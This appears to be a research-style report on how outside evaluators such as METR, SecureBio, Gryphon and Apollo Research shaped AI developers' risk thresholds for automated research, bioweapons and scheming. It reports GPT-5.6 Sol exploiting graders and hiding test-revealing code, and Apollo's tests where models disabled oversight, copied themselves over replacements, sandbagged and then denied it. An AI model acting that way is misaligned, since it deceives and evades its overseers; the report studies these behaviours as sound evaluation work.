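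In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged the model against a standard set by the developer, OpenAI's Critical level, and did not name a time horizon that would have alarmed it. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, the level below Critical. METR's opinion is consistent with that conclusion but does not support it, because a model can reach High and still be well short of Critical.

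### The failed measurement of June 2026

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, meaning it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

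| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard method. If cheating counted as success, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

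Cheating should not necessarily count as failure in a test of dangerous capability. A model that breaks into the grading code has not done the assigned work, but it has shown a skill that would matter to a developer worried about losing control of it. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same tasks could therefore get very different horizons for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

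The model would have exceeded an eight-hour limit, like the one in METR's example framework, on all three estimates, though the interval for the lowest extends down to five hours. Whether it exceeded a 40-hour limit would have depended on the counting rule. OpenAI had no limit in hours, so the failed measurement did not decide anything by itself.

METR did imply a pass criterion in the same report, but for behaviour. It was reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour so openly, because OpenAI had noticed the incidents, reported them to METR and avoided training the model on its chain of thought. Such training might have taught Sol to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Few readers of a system card would see a fall in recorded misbehaviour as a warning, and a developer that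 had never spoken to METR might well report it as progress.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR had already begun to look beyond testing single models before release. In May 2026 it published its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the first Frontier Risk Report, which covers agents in internal use between 16 February and 16 March. METR was studying the risk of a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is the old replication scenario moved inside the company, where an agent may already have computing power and access to code.

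All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought. They also gave METR non-public information, such as how they used the models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's own summary, adds that METR wrote a private report for each company and then asked the company which non-public evidence METR could publish. Except where METR noted otherwise, its conclusions did not rely on any other important redacted information. METR organised its findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it).

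METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Both "plausibly" and "minimal" limit the claim. It covers the companies as a group, without identifying any developer whose agents were more worrying than the rest, and it would be hard to derive a threshold from it.

The pilot is better evidence that METR spread a threat model and a set of questions. The assurance checklist that OpenAI answered in 2025 looks like an early version of the pilot's questionnaire, although METR does not say the two are connected in this way. OpenAI then gave METR updated answers to key parts of the questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR probably asked all four companies the same questions. If so, each had to consider whether its agents could escape control in the way METR described, but none had to write the answer into its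 framework.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for anything like an audit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

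### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's other reviews in 2026 concentrated on Anthropic. In May, METR published original and updated versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text largely as the updated version anticipated. In that version, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, a staff survey and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. If METR's comments prompted the revision, they influenced how Anthropic justified its conclusion about a threshold, but that does not mean they influenced where the threshold lies.

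METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The review of the section on automated research was part of a much larger investigation, in which Anthropic was the only participant. METR lists that investigation beside the Frontier Risk Report as its second risk assessment exercise.

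METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. METR gave Anthropic a full report of around 100 pages. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

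METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. With considerable uncertainty, it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not find a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

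The main public measurement METR used for this was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than METR's time horizon. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* gives METR's reasons for caution. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look more impressive.

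Staff gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up METR had worried about in 2025, yet the pace of progress had only doubled. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR considers hard to interpret. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers elsewhere, they reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR was sceptical even of that.

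### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, which would put it below its threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

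A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the estimate is 1.97 and could easily be off by several tenths. Anthropic's rule also requires judging whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. People with the same evidence could reasonably disagree, and people at METR did. After reading her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", though she was considering a later date than 15 July.

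On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It had judged in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, that this model did not meet the threshold by itself.

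METR may well have contributed to that decision, since Anthropic had seen METR's full report before publication and researchers from the two organisations had met frequently. But Anthropic did not credit METR in the passages Zinner quotes, and Anthropic's warning of 2 November came before METR's public report. Anthropic's own staff were also tracking the same data. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation, because the material Anthropic redacted includes its forecasts for future models. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

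METR now proposes the same kind of analysis to developers generally, separately from their pledges to embed evaluators. If METR found a doubling at OpenAI too, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

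## Biological threat models, tests and expert baselines from Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio

Developers agree more closely about biological weapons than about automated research. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that every safety framework released by a frontier developer mentions biological risk, even though language models do not specialise in biology. Epoch AI found that the first biological thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe a model that gives meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for help to experts or well-resourced groups.

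Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio both supplied biological expertise to several developers, Gryphon from 2023 and SecureBio most visibly since 2025. Either could have spread a threat model, a test or a view of which scores are concerning among these developers.

### Gryphon's questions and workshops for Anthropic

Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023. That December, its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, told a US Senate forum that Anthropic had originally approached the firm to probe its models for dangerous knowledge (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*).

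Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about knowledge gaps that could stop someone pursuing a biological weapon, from the choice of an agent to the effect of an attack. Because a model's answers can vary, they asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Answering correctly at least sometimes is a low bar, since a model that is right on only 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a novice might not recognise which answer was correct.

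Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models several months or a year older, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the next generation would make fewer mistakes, and that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk. A developer that accepted this argument would have reason to set a threshold before any of its models reached it.

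For a second project with Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and asked them which kinds of misuse were dangerous and which gaps in knowledge prevented them. The experts' scenarios went well beyond weapons to include damage to ecosystems, disruption of the biotechnology economy and the reconstruction of passages removed from sensitive documents. Anthropic's published biological thresholds have remained limited to weapons. According to Casagrande, Anthropic wanted the scenarios so that it could train its models not to help with them. The workshops therefore probably affected Anthropic's safeguards more than its thresholds.

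Casagrande also lists biosecurity policies for language models among Gryphon's services, and says the firm was creating evaluations with "several developers", of which he names only Anthropic. Gryphon was plausibly among the biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted for its first scaling policy. Casagrande wanted models compared with search engines and libraries, and that policy similarly compares them with search engines and textbooks. But the comparison is a natural one, and Anthropic may have thought of it without Gryphon.

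### Planning trials at RAND and OpenAI

Gryphon took part in two experiments that made this comparison with human participants. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the one at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND formed 12 teams of three people, who played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

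Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. RAND then combined the two averages into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0. One that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. RAND chose this formula because an attack needs both parts to work.

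Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would be very common even if the models made no difference. No plan was close to workable. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. RAND could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22.

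Casagrande had told the Senate forum that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better". RAND's final figures do not support this. Teams with one model scored 0.88 points higher for operational feasibility than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14), while teams with the other model scored 0.25 lower. Casagrande called the finding preliminary, though, and he may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense.

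RAND's results depended more on who was in a team than on whether it had a model. An extra team of people skilled at bypassing models' safeguards received the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to careful reading of published research. That team also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Most of the teams with the higher-scoring model complained that it refused to answer. The study therefore provides little evidence of what the same models could have done without safeguards, which capability thresholds usually concern.

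OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave half the participants GPT-4 as well as the internet. To avoid refusals, it gave the experts among them a version that answered dangerous questions directly. Everyone completed five tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task covered one stage in OpenAI's breakdown of biological threat creation: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

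Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks, trained the participants and designed the rubrics. The team based each task on a different agent and process to avoid teaching anyone a complete method. One of the Gryphon specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second outside expert and an OpenAI model then checked the grades. Casagrande is one of the trial's authors.

The graders scored answers out of ten for accuracy (whether they included the key steps), completeness (whether they included the necessary details) and innovation. An answer that missed a basic step got no marks for the later steps in that part of the task. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. The experts' 0.88 matches RAND's figure by coincidence, since the tasks and scales were different. OpenAI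 also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the tasks, and saw no clear effect on either.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Some large differences will appear by chance when there are many comparisons, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one. With ten comparisons, for example, a p-value would have to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without the correction. It also argued that the usual statistical standards are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a danger may be far worse.

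OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as its level of increased concern, although in principle only a 10 meant success. It also tried cut-offs of 7, 9 and 10. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and asked whether the field could agree on rules of thumb. So at the start of 2024, even a developer working closely with Gryphon had no accepted pass level to apply.

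### From Gryphon to Deloitte

On 29 April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join the company. About a year later, Deloitte graded a trial in which participants tried to plan, with Claude's help, how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reports Deloitte's role in its summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

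Anthropic formed groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, and gave them up to two days to write plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Former Gryphon specialists probably did the grading, since Deloitte had bought that expertise, but neither Deloitte nor the Future of Life Institute names the graders.

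| | RAND's study | OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | Anthropic's acquisition trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 people in 15 teams, including three extra teams | 100 individuals | Groups of 8 to 10 |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | One session of up to five hours | Up to two days |
| Product | A complete plan | Answers to five separate tasks | An acquisition plan |
| Scoring | Panel's judgement of feasibility, 1 to 9 | Point-by-point rubrics, 1 to 10 | Detailed rubric and count of critical errors |
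| Result | No significant difference | Small gains, not significant after correction | Much higher scores with Claude Opus 4 |
| Level of concern | None for the size of the difference | 8 out of 10 for accuracy | Five times the internet-only score |
| Gryphon's or Deloitte's part | 18 participants, two of eight graders, help with design | Tasks, rubrics, training, grading | Grading |

The stages in OpenAI's trial follow almost the same order as the topics of Gryphon's questions for Anthropic, though the questions divide the last stage more finely. Gryphon may have carried this threat model from one developer to the other. However, OpenAI credits Gryphon with writing a task for each stage, which does not necessarily mean that Gryphon chose the stages, and another biosecurity specialist would probably have divided the process similarly. The scoring has less in common with earlier work, since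 RAND's panel judged whole plans while OpenAI's graders looked for particular steps. OpenAI listed the different rubric as one possible reason it saw slightly more uplift than RAND had.

Gryphon helped design RAND's study, OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's first tests, so together they deserve less weight than three independent sources would. Developers that read this research would have been relying partly on the judgement of the same few specialists, which could have made their thresholds more alike even if none of them hired Gryphon. This cannot explain OpenAI's first thresholds, which the company published in December 2023, before the trial came out.

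Anthropic's fivefold level is hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%. The system card did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Epoch AI guessed was the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the higher score. Scores of 125% and 25% do give 0.8 under that formula, but reaching the level would still require a score above 100%.

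The levels used by OpenAI and Anthropic also measure different things. OpenAI's scores the answer itself, while Anthropic's measures how much better people's plans are with Claude than without a model. If search engines improved, people without a model would write better plans, so the same plan written with Claude would count as less uplift, but an answer's score on OpenAI's scale wouldn't change. No source identifies who chose either number or suggests that Gryphon or Deloitte carried one from company to company. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable trial in the latest reports of six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

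### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers a narrower skill than these trials and is much cheaper to repeat. It measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment and what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that researchers often rely on tacit knowledge for this, meaning practical know-how that colleagues share in conversation and rarely write down.

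SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research, many of them at a scientific conference. They had nearly six years' experience on average. The 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology from the start, along with a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous to include.

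SecureBio set the expert baseline by giving virologists questions from the areas in which they said they were most competent. They could use the internet and scored 22.1% on average. According to Epoch AI, they had to select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. With five statements, for example, random selection would succeed about once in 32 attempts, compared with once in four on a multiple-choice test with four options.

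OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared it with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, o3 outscored 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 81% of the experts, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, though SecureBio found this out only about a year later.

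The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, so the baseline measures how well individual experts identify that consensus. SecureBio found that they were worse at this than it had expected, and it thinks the models have absorbed the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents. A model that beats the baseline is better than a virologist working alone at predicting what a small group of virologists would recommend. In practice, virologists ask their colleagues, but the test does not compare models with a whole laboratory.

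SecureBio warns that the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, because all the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research. It still suggests, without tying the recommendation to a score, that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. It adds that legitimate researchers should have access to that guidance.

### How developers read the scores

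All five developers listed below cite SecureBio's tests, but Mueller and Donoughe do not say which test each one uses or whether any developer has to act on the result.

| Developer | Documented use | Reading of a score above the expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports the VCT | One input, alongside uplift trials and other tests |
| Google DeepMind | Reported the VCT under its earlier name, VMQA | No level for any single test by June 2025 |
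| OpenAI | Cites SecureBio's tests and had it assess GPT-5.5 | No level for any single test by June 2025 |
| Meta | Cites SecureBio's tests | No level for any single test by June 2025 |
| xAI | Cites SecureBio's tests | Unconfirmed |

The June 2025 entries come from Epoch AI's analysis of the latest model cards at the time. OpenAI had stopped reporting anything like the 8 out of 10 it had used in 2024. Google DeepMind relied most on automatically graded question sets, which made up about 80% of its biological evaluations, compared with about 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. A shared question set could in principle affect decisions most at Google DeepMind and least at Anthropic, the only one of the four to publish levels of concern for individual tests.

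xAI matters here because a framework that named both a benchmark and a required score would turn an implicit pass criterion into a published one. In a draft of its framework, xAI wrote that it had "examined utilizing" four biological evaluations. Epoch AI found no information on whether the company had actually used them. Neither Epoch AI nor Mueller and Donoughe report a score that xAI requires, so its case cannot count as evidence for or against a shared level.

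Anthropic has explained in the most detail how it interprets VCT results. It reports that Claude went from below the test's expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. To assess whether such knowledge would be useful in practice, Anthropic uses the acquisition trials, because they involve people and a comparison with the internet. The VCT score contributed to the doubt that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic does not present it as the trigger.

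### SecureBio's tests in 2026

When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had several newer question sets that were modelled on the VCT or designed to be harder, and it did not publish them in full. The scores below are for the later of the two pre-release versions it tested.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
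| VCT | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory methods | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the test |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

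GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, apart from one person who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before on the VCT. According to SecureBio, earlier OpenAI models had already beaten every expert on the other three tests. The comparison with experts can therefore no longer distinguish a new model from its predecessors, so a developer would need another measure to tell whether risk had increased.

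Refusals make the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the questions. If SecureBio counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would appear to know almost nothing about dangerous pathogens. If SecureBio leaves refusals out, Opus 4 ranks above GPT-5.5, but the questions it answered may not be typical of the rest. Two developers could agree that a model must not outscore experts and still disagree about whether Opus 4 did, because they treat refusals differently.

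SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 on practical computer tasks. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark has three tasks that combine biological reasoning with software use. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on it but not the best earlier models. A second benchmark, ABLE, has nine tasks in a protein-design workflow, and GPT-5.5 refused so many of them that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Sometimes the model declined a task, offered a safer alternative and then included much of what the original task required. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks, so counting refusals can make a model look safer than it is.

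Three SecureBio biologists then spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. They found that it usually gave general direction but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that it might still help people with experience. SecureBio did not thoroughly test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. It concluded that helping experts plan remained a critical concern. This concern is closer to the higher thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI than to the lower ones. A test that compares a model with experts working alone does not measure how much better those experts would do with the model's help.

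SecureBio gave OpenAI no pass mark in the assessment. Two months earlier, Mueller and Donoughe had said it was still unclear how scores on such benchmarks translate into real danger, and that their team would work on the question during 2026.

### Does troubleshooting skill help anyone build a weapon?

The developers' lower thresholds concern what a person with little training could do with a model's help, whereas the VCT measures which questions the model can answer. Using a VCT score to judge whether a model has reached one of these thresholds therefore requires an argument about what such a person could do with the model's answers, and critics have questioned several steps of that argument.

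GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that currently make an attack by a lone individual very unlikely. A model might weaken them by helping someone find a suitable pathogen, coaching them in the laboratory or helping them plan the operation. GovAI proposes a separate capability threshold for each. The VCT tests troubleshooting, which is only one part of laboratory coaching, and does not test the other two barriers. The questions Gryphon wrote for Anthropic covered more of the process but in less depth.

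A novice might also not know enough to ask a good troubleshooting question. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. Its virologists wrote questions about the problems they thought people were most likely to fail to solve without experienced guidance. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a novice would understand the advice and carry it out correctly.

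Epoch AI makes this point about somatic tacit knowledge, its term for the physical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work. Neither written tests nor trials in which participants only write plans can measure this skill. Epoch AI also mentions access to well-equipped laboratories as an obstacle, since they are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. It doubts that either objection is decisive, because experts on synthetic viruses do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

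The few laboratory experiments have not settled the matter. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. It took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think, but acknowledged that the experiment was very small and the protocols fairly simple. It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum. A randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025 has since found no significant overall benefit from AI help. Its central estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, and the range ran from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling. The models were older than those SecureBio tested in 2026.

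Unlike the sceptics, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They also want better benchmarks based on the tasks an attacker would have to complete, so even they do not consider the existing tests sufficient.

Epoch AI considers the VCT considerably more informative than the other two benchmarks that developers report most often, one of which resembles a science quiz. It still thinks benchmark results are mainly useful when a model does badly, because the model then probably adds little risk. The meaning of a high score is unclear. Epoch AI therefore found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it judged that Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards because nobody could rule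 out the danger.

### "Better than experts" as a pass criterion

The best evidence that the expert baseline became an implicit pass criterion is Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, which called the VCT saturated because the model had outscored the experts. A test is normally called saturated when models approach the highest possible score. Epoch AI thought the description was probably a mistake, since the best result was 43.8% and it was implausible that half the questions were faulty. But the word makes sense if Anthropic used the test mainly to show that a model was not yet dangerous, because the test could no longer show this once the model had outscored the experts.

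Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did better than three-quarters of SecureBio's virologists in October 2024, but Anthropic did not apply stronger safeguards until Claude Opus 4, for which it also had results from the acquisition trial and several other tests. This suggests that outperforming experts was not enough to require those safeguards, though Anthropic may not have had SecureBio's scores for the earlier model in time. There is even less evidence about other developers. They report how their models compare with experts, but no published rule specifies what they should do when a model does better.

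The record supports the weaker claim that SecureBio made it easy for developers to compare models with an expert baseline, because it published a human score beside every model's score. Developers could treat a score below the baseline as reassuring, while a score above it meant that they needed other evidence to argue that a model was safe. However, comparing AI systems with human experts was common long before the VCT, and METR did the same with software engineers. SecureBio may therefore have given developers a baseline for biology without being the source of the idea of using one.

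SecureBio's influence on safeguards is better documented. Mueller and Donoughe report that their team supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to filter the data for several frontier models. SecureBio has also assembled BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts sorted into those it thinks a model should refuse and those it thinks a model should answer. Developers that use this material adopt SecureBio's view of which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Mueller and Donoughe do not name the developers, so outsiders cannot check whether models built with the material have become more alike in what they refuse.

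## Apollo Research's scheming tests across developers

Apollo Research has run scheming tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta since 2024. Its tests and vocabulary have spread among these developers, but there is little sign that a common threshold has. A threshold for scheming is harder to write as an if-then rule than one for biology or automated research, because scheming depends on what a model can do and also on what it tends to do when its inputs suggest nobody will notice.

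### How the December 2024 tests worked

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on Apollo's research, Meinke (2025) says a model needs three things to scheme. It must pursue a goal coherently, understand that its developers are monitoring it and did not intend this goal, and conclude that it should undermine them. A model that had all three by itself would be hard to catch, since it would hide them. Apollo therefore supplied the goal and the knowledge of the conflict in the text the model read, and tested only whether the model drew the conclusion. This is why Apollo calls the behaviour "in-context" scheming.

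In one scenario, the model plays a traffic-planning system whose goal is to put public transport ahead of general traffic. A user asks it to allocate resources, and it works in an isolated computer environment with a command line. The files it needs include a message between its developers showing that they care more about general traffic, have installed monitoring, and will shut the model off if it does not do what they want. The model can comply, pursue its own goal openly, or pursue it covertly, for instance by disabling the monitoring first. Only the covert option, which Claude 3 Opus sometimes took, counts as scheming.

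Apollo also tested for behaviour that looks obedient but has the wrong motive, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Models took a maths test after reading that their developers would remove their mathematical abilities if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, according to TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception*.

*Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* lists the six models Apollo tested: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 from Google, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. Generally, o1 schemed the most and GPT-4o the least. In most runs, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered. In others, it only stated the goal. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) shows how much the extra instruction changed o1's behaviour.

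| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1, strong instruction | o1, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 5% | 1% or less |
| Tried to copy itself over its replacement | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly manipulated data | 0% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo questioned o1 afterwards, the model usually denied what it had done. Meinke reports denials in over 85% of cases, and OpenAI reports about 99%. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus mostly admitted what they had done.

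Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that Apollo did not claim the test scenarios were realistic, or that the behaviour could lead to catastrophe with the capabilities models then had. Apollo thought o1 was too weak an agent to cause a catastrophe this way, though it had not designed the tests to assess that risk directly. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety non-profit Redwood Research, told TIME that results of this kind are often off by 50% but not usually by 90%.

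Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* initially reported the 5% and 2% figures without mentioning the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs. Transformer added that detail a day later, after readers complained, but still considered the result notable because a user could easily give a model such an instruction without bad intentions.

### From o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published Apollo's o1 results in the system card's section on outside testers. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI scored models on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and only those scores governed release. Apollo's finding fit none of these categories. Apollo recommended that developers monitor future models' reasoning for scheming when the models work as agents in high-stakes settings, such as automated AI research. OpenAI was already experimenting with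 something similar, an AI monitor that had flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 answers as deceptive, so it is unclear whether the advice changed its plans.

Apollo Research's own summaries of its later system-card entries show the conclusions changing:

| Date | Model | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Lower scheming risk than o1 |
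| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | More strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | Sandbagging and strong recognition of tests |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores at sabotaging AI research, above the human baseline |
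| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Highest rate of test recognition Apollo had seen |
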